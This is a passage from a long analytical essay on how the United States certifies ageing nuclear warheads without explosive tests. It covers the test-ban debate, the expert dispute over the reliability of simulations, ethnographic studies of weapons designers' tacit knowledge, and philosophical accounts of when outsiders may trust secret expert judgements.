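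The law that protects directors who give unwelcome advice does not cover scientists like Morse and Kidder. Kidder was protected in another way, because six members of Congress had asked for him by name. The laboratory gave him access and issued his report beside its own. Morse had no such backing and had to take his case to the officials responsible for the weapon. The public can therefore compare two opposing reports from 1987 but has only brief quotations from the W76 dispute.

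None of these safeguards removes the laboratories' shared interest with the NNSA. The agency pays for the laboratories' work, including their reviews of each other, and grades the contractors that run them. It must also defend the programme to Congress. In the W76 dispute, the official who publicly rejected the critics' case was also responsible for the arsenal. Congress controls the money, but it relies on the same experts to explain what the weapons need. Civiak thought few members would vote against funds that those experts called essential.

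Favourable studies of the programme's value can come from people with a stake in it. Dixon (2014) concluded in *The Artisanal Nuke*, an Air Force publication, that stewardship was worth its cost but could be more cost-effective. Mary Dixon was an adviser on government relations at Livermore.

Civiak and Miller, who disagree about almost everything else, both want an outside review. In 2006 Civiak asked Congress to appoint an independent commission to compare stewardship with cheaper ways of maintaining the weapons. One was his own plan to replace worn parts with near-identical copies, which he estimated would save $2 billion in its first year. Congress could learn from Miller's proposed review whether its confidence in the weapons is justified, but the reviewers would not have to consider whether the laboratories could do the job for less money.

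## The test ban debate over whether simulation can certify weapons

In 1999 the Senate debated President Clinton's request to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, military and civilian. Ratification would have turned a pause in testing into a lasting legal commitment, so senators had to consider whether the laboratories' simulations, smaller experiments and expert reviews could permanently replace tests. The Senate rejected the treaty, but the United States has not resumed testing, and scientists and officials still dispute whether it can keep certifying weapons without tests.

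### What the treaty bans

The treaty Clinton signed on 24 September 1996 does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Diplomats call this the zero-yield rule, although plutonium in a permitted subcritical experiment still releases a little fission energy. In *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT* (2023), Hruby said that some American experiments in Nevada contain nuclear materials but none starts a self-sustaining reaction.

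The United States could have sought a limit above zero yield. During an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, it conducted "hydronuclear" tests, in which a chain reaction began but released no more energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Miller writes that such tests cost too much for the little they reveal, and that the value of a nuclear test falls with its yield. Mark Schneider, who wants testing to resume, objects that the zero-yield rule also rules out tests of working scale models of weapons and tests of whether a warhead stays safe if its explosive goes off at a single point.

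Clinton had chosen the zero-yield rule in August 1995 and attached six conditions, known as safeguards. Under the first five, the United States would run the stewardship programme, keep its laboratories strong, remain able to resume testing, and improve its monitoring of other countries and its intelligence about them. Under the sixth, if the secretaries of defense and energy told the President that they no longer had high confidence in a type of weapon critical to the deterrent, the President would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test. The treaty lets a country leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and Clinton declared in advance that a reliable stockpile was such an interest.

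Miller recalls that the laboratory directors considered stewardship a calculated risk and asked for safeguards, including a rigorous annual assessment. The right to withdraw from the treaty protects the country only against faults that the assessment can detect, because nobody would know to withdraw over a fault that only an explosion would reveal.

### The 1999 vote

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Republican senators argued that the treaty would hamper the modernisation of the arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected. The laboratories could speak with most authority on the reliability of the weapons. In 1987 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that tests were "an indispensable part of the design process". The three laboratory directors who appeared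 before the same committee on 7 October 1999 were more hopeful but offered no guarantee.

Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought that a strongly supported stewardship programme had an excellent chance of keeping the weapons safe and reliable without tests. Paul Robinson of Sandia said that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. In a joint statement the next day, the directors said they were confident that a fully supported programme would work, and pointed to the right to withdraw from the treaty if it did not. Both supporters and opponents of the treaty could cite the directors' remarks. The directors were predicting that a research programme would succeed, which is harder than judging whether a weapon works today. Much of the equipment the programme needed did not yet exist, and the National Ignition Facility was ten years from completion.

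On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". It needed a two-thirds majority. Only four Republicans voted in favour, so the vote is a better guide to the parties' positions than to senators' views of the technical evidence.

### Two studies by the National Academies

After the vote, the National Academies examined the technical questions with access to classified information. In 2002 its committee concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under the treaty, provided that the laboratories received enough money and spent it on that task. It noted that even when the country was free to test, nobody had identified a need to explode stockpile weapons at regular intervals. A second committee reached much the same conclusion in 2012 and extended it into the foreseeable future. It found that the laboratories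 had become better at maintaining the weapons without tests than the 2002 committee had expected.

Both committees were better informed than the Senate had been, and the second had ten more years of results to judge. But they relied on the same kinds of evidence as the laboratories and could not compare any current weapon with a new nuclear test. Critics of the treaty argue that no amount of expertise can make up for that missing comparison.

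### The argument that confidence is eroding

In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019), John Hopkins and David Sharp, both retired from Los Alamos, accept that stewardship has greatly advanced the science. But they argue that the weapons have changed since the country tested them, and that small changes can have large effects on how a weapon explodes. They say a simulation can be trusted to judge those effects only if it has a record of correct predictions, which nobody can build without nuclear tests. They conclude that the laboratories run a risk of serious error and cannot control it.

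Schneider drew on this argument in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* in September 2025, and Miller replied that November. Miller rejects a sentence saying that the ability to predict how today's weapons would perform "cannot be demonstrated, without a nuclear test program". He attributes it to Schneider, but it appears word for word in Hopkins and Sharp's 2019 article, so he is also replying to them.

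Hopkins and Sharp argue that weapons change through ageing, the replacement of aged parts, deliberate modifications that make them easier to manufacture, and perhaps in ways nobody has noticed. Most of the old test data come from newly made devices. Miller agrees that the country has never tested a stockpile weapon in its present aged state, but he replies that scientists can often study each change separately. They can measure the ageing of high explosive directly, test some other effects at a smaller scale where the same equations apply, and compare the structure of aged materials with that of new samples. He judges the remaining risk to be minimal, much like the risk designers accepted when they altered a stockpile weapon to test it.

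The two sides therefore agree that the weapons have changed, and public evidence supports them, since JASON has reported measurable effects of age in plutonium. They disagree about whether the changes matter. Hopkins and Sharp accept that remaking the weapons would remove the effects of age, but in 2019 the country could remake only very small numbers and had no quick way to test the copies.

**Effects of small changes.** Designers had to fit high yields into light, compact warheads, and Hopkins and Sharp argue that in such highly optimised designs a small defect can do serious harm. Several small changes can also combine. Suppose, for example, that a primary has a margin of 10 and five changes each remove 1. If the losses only add up, half the margin remains. If each pair of changes also removes 0.5 through their interaction, the ten pairs remove another 5 and no margin remains. Experiments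 would show a loss of 1 for any single change and only 2.5 for any two together. Studying changes separately, as Miller describes, could miss the full loss unless the simulations combine them correctly.

Miller answers that a weapon with a large margin, one far from failure, can absorb such losses. He says the laboratories have increased margins at every opportunity. Schneider had argued that they could not, because adding plutonium or uranium would make an accident more dangerous, but Miller replies that other methods, such as changing the boost gas, avoid the problem.

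Hopkins and Sharp are right about the general danger, as the unexplained low yields of the W68 and W84 showed. Whether any current warhead is close enough to failure for a small change to ruin it depends on its margins, which are secret, so the question cannot be answered from public evidence.

The laboratories now calibrate some simulations to non-nuclear experiments and, Hopkins and Sharp report, accept them only if they then match old nuclear tests of the same device. Hopkins and Sharp object that those devices were new when tested. They allow that scientists may one day write a code that can predict how an aged weapon will perform, but say that to show this, the code would have to make correct predictions in advance, repeatedly. Miller puts more weight on how well modern codes match the old tests.

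Hopkins and Sharp have the better account of what makes evidence strong, but their standard is very demanding. Twenty correct predictions in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a code is right at least 86 per cent of the time. The testing era, with about 15 tests for each type of warhead, never produced the kind of record Hopkins and Sharp now require of a code. Designers in that era needed to trust the code less because they had exploded something close to the weapon in question.

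They describe the loss of that evidence as a change of standard, from "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" to an "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". In 1994 JASON wanted stewardship to maintain confidence to standards "not substantially different" from those of the testing era, according to a passage that Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz quote. Miller denies that the basis of the judgement has changed, because experts always had to decide how far a test applied to the weapons in the field. How much evidence is enough is partly a policy question, and classified data could inform the answer but not determine it.

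Hopkins and Sharp argue that the programme has no record of predicting the nuclear performance of a complete weapon in its current condition. Miller says that it already makes such predictions "on a regular basis", but his examples concern explosives, materials and scaled experiments. Hopkins and Sharp are right about this, which anyone can see without a clearance, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Miller disagrees with them about whether the country needs to demonstrate that it can make such predictions. Sharp and Wood-Schultz cite the failed ignition campaign at Livermore, where full experiments came only at the end, as an example of what can happen without that demonstration.

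Hopkins and Sharp give good reasons to think that the laboratories could be badly wrong about a weapon without knowing it, but they don't estimate how likely that is, so the risk may be small even if nobody can control it. They aren't reassured that no problem has required a test since stewardship began, because tests uncovered some of the serious problems of the past. They also reject simply retiring any weapon with a suspicious fault, because they think deterioration rather than planning would then decide the size and make-up of the arsenal.

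### What new tests could add

Schneider compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flying them. Miller responds in a footnote that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time, but he adds that they all undergo extensive tests, which concedes much of Schneider's point. The better reply is that the warheads in service are not new designs, and that the United States never tested warheads in numbers or conditions comparable to its aircraft tests.

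Schneider and Miller also disagree about cost. Schneider claims that one year's operating cost of the National Ignition Facility would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile's safety and effectiveness and even develop new weapons. Miller puts that cost at about $400 million, while the 1985 testing programme cost about four times as much in today's money. Schneider blames the absence of tests for slow and expensive refurbishments, while Miller considers the factories the main bottleneck.

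A single test would also take time to prepare. In October 2025 a nominee told senators he knew of no plans for an explosion, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) added that the NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to plan and conduct a full underground test but only six to ten months for a simple one. A simple test would presumably carry fewer instruments, so it would be better suited to sending a political signal than to answering the questions Hopkins and Sharp raise.

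### The President's order

Three weeks later, at the end of October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that "because of other countries testing programs" he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" immediately. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that exploding warheads is the Energy Department's job. The Department of War does test missiles, and Russia had just announced tests of a cruise missile and a torpedo, both nuclear-powered, so the order might have concerned delivery systems.

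Other officials gave different explanations. Vice President Vance said the country sometimes had to test the arsenal to make sure it worked, then added that "we know that it does work properly". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called resuming tests "very responsible". Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that on 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the planned tests as "non-critical explosions" that would check all the other parts of a weapon. The laboratories were already doing that kind of work.

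The State Department offered a new explanation on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired. The under secretary for arms control, DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had meant secret Russian and Chinese nuclear tests (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests, and China of conducting an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", or exploding a device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

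China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Its ambassador in Vienna cited Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, who had said that its monitors detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This does not clear China, because the monitors could miss a very small or decoupled explosion. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and opposes a return to testing, calls the available seismic data inconclusive. The public is again being asked to accept a technical judgement based on evidence it can't see.

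The administration's reason for testing therefore differs from Hopkins and Sharp's. In March the officer chosen to lead Strategic Command told senators he saw no need for explosive tests and supported the latest annual certification, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May, Salem (2026), in *Wright*, reported that the energy secretary saw no need for them either, though he and the NNSA's administrator acknowledged that the President could order them for other reasons.

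Matching the alleged tests would do little to answer doubts about the stockpile. Newsday reported that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said "equal basis" meant matching whatever China or Russia had done, not "Ivy Mike-style atmospheric testing". Ivy Mike was the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. By Yeaw's standard, American tests would be small. An explosion that barely became supercritical would not show whether an aged primary still gives enough yield to ignite its secondary.

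### What happened in 2026

American law only weakly limits the President's power to resume nuclear testing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a defence bill would end the moratorium because it banned tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". But the 1992 law already contains that exception, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since the ban took effect in 1996. In June 2026 Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada proposed a stricter limit. Under his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, the country could test only if a foreign state did so after the new law took effect or if there was a technical need, and the President would have to notify Congress at least 180 days ahead.

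Some Republican offices in the Senate considered the opposite course, a measure to better prepare the Energy Department for extremely low-yield tests. The Senate committee handling that year's defence policy took up no amendments on testing, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. In August Yeaw was still arguing that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing, as Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*.

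NNSA (2026) announced that on 30 September its scientists set off chemical high explosive with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel and recorded it with seismometers and other sensors. They wanted to learn how to detect decoupled tests like the one they believe China conducted. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported that the administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Kimball also wants the nuclear powers to agree on ways to check their former test sites. Such visits could help establish whether anyone is cheating, but they would not help the laboratories judge an ageing warhead.

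By late September the United States had conducted no nuclear test and Trump had not repeated the order. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 188 countries that have signed the test ban treaty and 179 that have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until all 44 countries named in an annex have done both. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

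The organisation's monitoring stations already operate, but its inspectors can't demand access to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. In November they were practising in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Floyd discussed the exercise in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The headline quotes Floyd and translates as "It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear tests".

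## What ethnographers and sociologists found about trust among weapons scientists

While politicians argued over the test ban, weapons scientists had to decide whose judgement to trust without tests. A few anthropologists and sociologists have studied how they did it. The anthropologists spent long periods among the scientists as ethnographers to learn how they saw their work, while the sociologists relied mainly on interviews. The researchers broadly agree that scientists had used nuclear tests to learn which designers to believe as well as which designs worked. They disagree about how much the laboratories lost when US testing stopped in 1992, and how well the laboratories have replaced what they lost.

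### Tests that made reputations

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who later reconstructed O'Leary's 1993 meeting, studied Livermore as the Cold War was ending. He told Caldicott, in *Designed for death*, that life there revolved around designing and testing new weapons, and that designers lived for getting more explosive force out of smaller ones. One designer told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that some men cried at the reaction to theirs (quoted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). In Gusterson's account, a successful test showed both that the device worked and that its designer was capable.

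Laura McNamara, another anthropologist, came to Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there as a researcher and observer. Her *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002) describes the testing era as a repeating cycle. Designers proposed a device, and physicists, engineers, machinists and drillers then spent six months to five years preparing to explode it. Hundreds of people might work on one test, and no one understood all of it. Newcomers started with small responsibilities and earned larger ones, so each test also trained the people who would run later tests.

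A senior designer, whom McNamara calls Robert, said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapon designers had nothing similar because nuclear tests had already shown who was competent. Without tests, he asked, who would certify the experts and, later, "who will certify their replacements?"

McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) explains that military planners also trusted the designers because of their record of making very different devices work, not because of statistics from repeated tests of each weapon. The title is what a senior engineer at Los Alamos used to say while pointing to a map of Nevada.

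The tests were less decisive than the engineer implied. Designers told MacKenzie that a prediction was "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. One said that several models might account for the same result, and that each could be completely wrong in other circumstances. A test could therefore make a designer's reputation without showing that the reasoning behind the design was right.

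### Skill that nobody could write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The two sociologists had no security clearances, and they asked about how weapons were designed, not about the features of any weapon. They first published their argument in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it in a book.

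Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions, for example. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Another said that the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers had to learn which results to trust by comparing simulations with tests for years alongside experienced colleagues.

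The interviewees thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy. If training took ten years, only designers who joined by 1982 had finished it when testing stopped. Someone who joined that year at 28 would now be 72.

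Factories also depended on unwritten skill. Workers making the W84 warhead had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another metal to it, and they could check this better by eye than with any instrument. Parts also picked up nicks and scratches. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers considered 150 to 200 reports of such flaws a month for each weapon system and decided which flaws mattered. Reading those decisions might not teach a later designer how to judge new flaws.

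MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill might die out. Engineers would still have the drawings and the physics, but would in a sense have to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this possibility "uninvention".

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that their interviews alone could not establish that the designers' judgement was irreplaceable. The designers had reasons to say it was, since some were fighting a test ban and all belonged to an elite whose work was under threat. The two sociologists therefore also looked at history. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits at Los Alamos five lectures that already contained the basic idea of an atomic bomb. Turning the idea into a weapon took more than two years and a large engineering organisation. The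 Soviet and British programmes later set out to reproduce an American design, but still had to work much of it out for themselves.

This history does not depend on designers' accounts of themselves, so it is stronger evidence that drawings and theory are not enough. But it concerns people building their first bomb, while American scientists have to maintain existing weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that their argument had some limits, since later builders would know that a bomb was possible, civilian nuclear power would preserve some of the skills, and a crude weapon might need less judgement than a modern one. The physics of large, simple weapons is fairly forgiving. Designers agreed that judgement mattered most for compact weapons near a cliff, and American designers had pushed their primaries in that direction.

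### Teaching designers without tests

After testing stopped, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. The laboratories began to scan old documents, and Sandia filmed groups of experts discussing past projects and made the recordings searchable.

McNamara doubted that this could preserve what the experts knew. A memo or a set of code inputs had meant something to people preparing a particular test, but later readers who found it might not know why it had mattered. McNamara watched a retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s test. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data and said, "This is all in my head."

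Politics and secrecy also hindered efforts to preserve weapons knowledge. In 1998 Sandia planned a flight test of a bomb guidance system to give its engineers practice. Critics accused Sandia of evading the limits Congress had set on weapon design, and the laboratory cancelled the project. The following year an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a searchable network of weapon knowledge would be an extraordinary target for spies, and nobody built one. McNamara noted that most staff were also too busy with the current stockpile to spend much time on the loss of old skills.

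Designers at Los Alamos created TITANS, a two-year classified course for recent PhDs. Each student wrote a thesis and defended it before senior designers. McNamara sat in on classes in 1999 and heard lecturers mix weapon physics with stories of embarrassing failures and of designers who had made an unpromising idea work. A young designer of secondaries, who worked with two respected veterans, said, "I'm learning the lore."

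The course came closer than the archives to replacing what scientists had learned from tests, because students worked with people who had seen their own predictions fail. It also gave newcomers the kind of examination Robert had missed. But a student who persuades the examiners may still be wrong about the weapon, and eventually the examiners will have taken the course themselves.

Some older designers and engineers feared that younger staff would be unable to carry out a test if a President ordered one. Others worried that people without test experience would not understand the most serious weapon problems, or that the government would not trust them. The founders of the course also feared a split between an older generation that cared about the stockpile and a younger one that considered weapons research outdated. Senior designers told JASON they had related worries about simulations.

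Gusterson and McNamara disagree about how bored the younger scientists were. Several people at Livermore told Gusterson that stewardship was boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". His later essay, *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, describes weapon design as a craft that had shrunk over three generations. McNamara saw little boredom among the Los Alamos designers, old or young. Both may have been right about the people they met, because they studied different laboratories and people who choose a demanding two-year course are probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

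### Designers who became assessors

After testing stopped, designers mostly assessed old weapons instead of inventing new ones. During the Cold War, the laboratories had replaced weapons so often that their average age never exceeded 15 years. One designer told McNamara, "We're not designers anymore and some people around here don't like that idea ..."

Joseph Masco, an anthropologist who studied the nuclear weapons project in New Mexico, called stockpile stewardship "weapons gerontology". His 2004 article, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes how scientists spoke of weapons that had birth defects, got sick, went for check-ups and had autopsies. He also quoted a former deputy director at Los Alamos, who said the laboratory knew how to design new weapons but not how to certify ageing ones. The official was answering activists who suspected the laboratory wanted new facilities for designing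 weapons, so the remark also helped justify the spending.

Masco thought the programme had originally tried to freeze both the bombs and their makers' knowledge as they were in 1992. In his view, the bomb also seemed less threatening to scientists who never saw one explode. By contrast, McNamara met an engineer, guiding new staff around the Nevada test site in 1999, who had watched a blast send a ripple across the desert and wanted to bring every world leader there to see one. Neither observation shows that younger scientists judge weapons less carefully, but simulating a weapon's yield would not reveal a change in how threatening the bomb seems to them.

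MacKenzie and Spinardi expected certification to rely much more on explicit knowledge, especially computer simulation, once explosive testing ended. They found that many designers dreaded this. McNamara saw the scientists' own account of their uncertainty become the new basis for confidence. Statisticians at Los Alamos gained influence, and one TITANS student worked with them for a time to learn their methods.

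In a 2012 article, sociologists Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke of Colgate University described stewardship as a repair of the laboratories' credibility. That description fits much of what McNamara saw. The laboratories kept their mission, their senior experts and their habit of reviewing one another's work, while new machines and methods replaced nuclear tests. On this view, people trusted the codes partly because designers with test experience had checked them.

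Not everyone accepted stewardship as a substitute for full testing. Robert told McNamara that the yearly certification had replaced the testing programme but was "a paper exercise". Gusterson called the full test a "forbidden experiment" for weapons scientists, some of whom felt bitter about losing it. But many people who thought the country would one day have to test again still worked on stewardship, so their cooperation is not evidence that they thought it was enough.

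### How much the studies can show

These studies drew on few people and had limited access. McNamara named access and funding among the main reasons anthropologists rarely study the weapons laboratories. MacKenzie and Spinardi could report what designers said about their judgement, but could not compare it with classified test results. Ethnographers could watch scientists teach and argue, but could not publish the secret parts of the arguments. The studies are therefore good evidence of how scientists came to trust one another, but much weaker evidence of whether that trust was deserved.

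Some of the researchers also worked for the laboratories, which must check their employees' publications for secrets before releasing them. Sandia published McNamara's 2006 paper as one of its own reports. The report repeats Robert's remarks about certifying the experts, but an ellipsis replaces the passage containing his harshest remark, in which he called the yearly certification a paper exercise. McNamara may only have been shortening the quotation, and the report criticises the laboratories elsewhere, including for their uneven efforts to preserve knowledge.

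McNamara also wrote in that report that there had been "no open challenges" to the credibility of the deterrent, although former insiders had publicly questioned the W76 the year before. They doubted one type of warhead, not the whole deterrent, but such a study might have examined the dispute as a breakdown in trust. Richard Morse complained that reviewers had dropped him from the W76 review. His complaint raises the question of how the community treats a member who thinks a weapon may not work, which the study of training and shared stories leaves open.

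There has been less research on the period since 2015, when the last people with test experience were leaving. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie treats the weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings that a disarming country would have to dismantle. His example is the American complex after the Cold War, and he counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of the process. This extends MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since skills could disappear while the institutions that need them survive, but it is more about disarmament than about how today's designers decide whom to believe.

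Most of the detailed observations date from the 1990s and early 2000s, when newcomers could still ask a veteran what a strange result meant. McNamara described young designers entering a world without design work, but Livermore now has two new warheads in development. Their designers can again learn by making choices, sending parts to a factory and seeing what comes back, though not from a full explosion. No one can yet judge MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about two generations, because only 34 years have passed since the last test and the laboratories never stopped working on the weapons.

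## When an outsider may rely on a closed process

Ethnographers could watch weapon scientists decide whom to trust, but citizens and most members of Congress have to judge the same scientists using published conclusions and whatever they can learn about how the scientists reached them.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about stewardship often mix up three questions: whether the weapons work, whether the scientists are justified in thinking so, and whether a person who has not seen the evidence is justified in believing the scientists. The answers can differ, because scientists may be careless in assessing a warhead that works, and careful scientists may still vouch for a faulty one. Citizens may have good reasons to trust scientists who turn out to be wrong.

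Warrant is what justifies a person in holding a belief. A designer who has studied the test data may have warrant for trusting a warhead when a senator has none. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, an article on trust in computers, likewise treats the public as a separate party that must justify its own belief in a system's results.

Suppose the scientists are 95 per cent sure a warhead works. A senator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that their confidence is well founded, and would put the chance that the warhead works at 70 per cent if their confidence is not well founded. The senator should then be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 per cent, sure that the warhead works. The five-point difference comes entirely from doubts about the scientists, so the senator needs better reasons to trust them.

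### Relying on other people's reasons

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the studies. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that such beliefs can be rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even without understanding the expert's reasons. But the layperson's trust adds nothing to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. A chain of people who trust one another is only sound if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

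Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Hardwig suggested that in such cases perhaps only the group as a whole knows the result. More than 1,000 people contribute to the annual assessment at Los Alamos, so the same may be true of the claim that a warhead works.

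Hardwig thought that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts, but could refuse if the experts had a stake in the answer, were lying, or were covering for their peers. These suspicions matter less among colleagues, who can test a biased expert's arguments for themselves. Hardwig saw no rational way for a layperson to choose between the best experts when they disagree, so his account is little help to a senator who has to vote on a question that divides them.

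### Calculations that nobody can follow

Much of the evidence at the end of the chain now comes from computers. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque to a person who could never know them all. He argues that most scientific computing is essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group can examine every step.

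Livermore's El Capitan performs about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. A person checking one calculation every second would need about 32 billion years to check one second of its work. A senator is barred by law from seeing a warhead simulation. A security clearance would remove that barrier, but the simulation would still be impossible to follow.

People trust many processes they cannot follow. A café owner can rely on an espresso machine without watching the water move through it if the machine has nearly always made good coffee. Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to simulations in *Grounds for Trust*, arguing that a researcher is justified in believing a result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán has since extended the argument to algorithms in general, as an alternative to requiring that people see how the algorithms work.

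Durán and Formanek list four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable: verification and validation, agreement among different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. For weapon codes, verification can continue without nuclear tests, but there has been no new data from a complete explosion to validate against since 1992. The history of simulation at the laboratories includes the failed ignition campaign as well as later successes. Judging an aged warhead therefore relies heavily on experts to decide how far the old tests still apply.

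Their example of agreement among models comes from epidemiology. One simulation of an influenza epidemic in Italy represented individual people, while another represented whole populations linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people would catch the disease. The researchers traced that difference to a simplified assumption about how people mix. Los Alamos and Livermore also compare their codes, but a senator cannot read the comparison to see which differences remain unexplained.

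### Goldman's tests and an unclassified report

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig was too pessimistic about laypeople. He proposed five kinds of evidence they could use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests, and track records.

A senator might want to apply these tests to JASON's 2005 report on margins and uncertainties. The main report is unclassified, but a short classified appendix covers how the method applies to actual weapons. The cover page limited distribution to the Department of Defense, the NNSA and its laboratories, so the senator would have had to ask the NNSA for a copy. JASON called the method "highly promising" but unfinished, and thought it could help the laboratories explain themselves to Congress and the press.

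**Arguments.** Goldman accepts that a novice can rarely judge technical arguments directly. But if one expert answers every objection and a rival answers none, the first probably knows the subject better, although a polished debater can give a false impression. Secrecy undermines this test because an official who does not answer a critic may have either no answer or a classified one. The test works better when both sides can write at length, as Kidder and Miller did in 1987, or when a reviewer's concerns appear beside the laboratories' replies, as with JASON's 2019 letter. The 2005 report contains only JASON's side.

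**Agreement.** More experts on one side do not always mean more evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. Let *H* be the claim that a warhead works, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Goldman shows that Y's agreement strengthens the evidence by the ratio

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

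Suppose a senator gives the warhead a 50 per cent chance of working, and X's opinion raises that to 75 per cent. If Y would agree with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X was right, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement leaves the chance at 75 per cent. If Y would agree 90 per cent of the time when X was right but only 45 per cent when X was wrong, the ratio is 2 and Y's agreement raises the chance to 86 per cent.

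The senator can learn that Los Alamos and Livermore have separate codes and managers, which is a reason to expect a ratio above 1. But secrecy hides how often one laboratory has caught the other's errors, and the two may make the same mistakes. Known disagreements are evidence that the reviewers do not simply follow each other.

**Credentials.** An outsider can still mostly use this test. The 2005 report names its contributors, including the physicists Freeman Dyson, Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin, and anyone can look up their careers. The senator can learn less about a laboratory's designers, because their most relevant work is secret. Goldman also notes that credentials ultimately rest on the judgement of those who award them. Robert, a Los Alamos designer, had asked who would make that judgement once nuclear tests had ended.

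**Interests.** Budgets are public, so the senator can see that the NNSA commissioned JASON's study and pays for the laboratories' work. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders could make that count because the studies were public, but they cannot count how often classified reviews reach conclusions that suit their sponsors. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to win funding, which a novice would struggle to detect.

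Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Checking as directly whether a warhead would work requires exploding it. The senator can check other predictions, such as those about fusion yields, delivery dates and costs, but success with those is only indirect evidence of skill with warheads.

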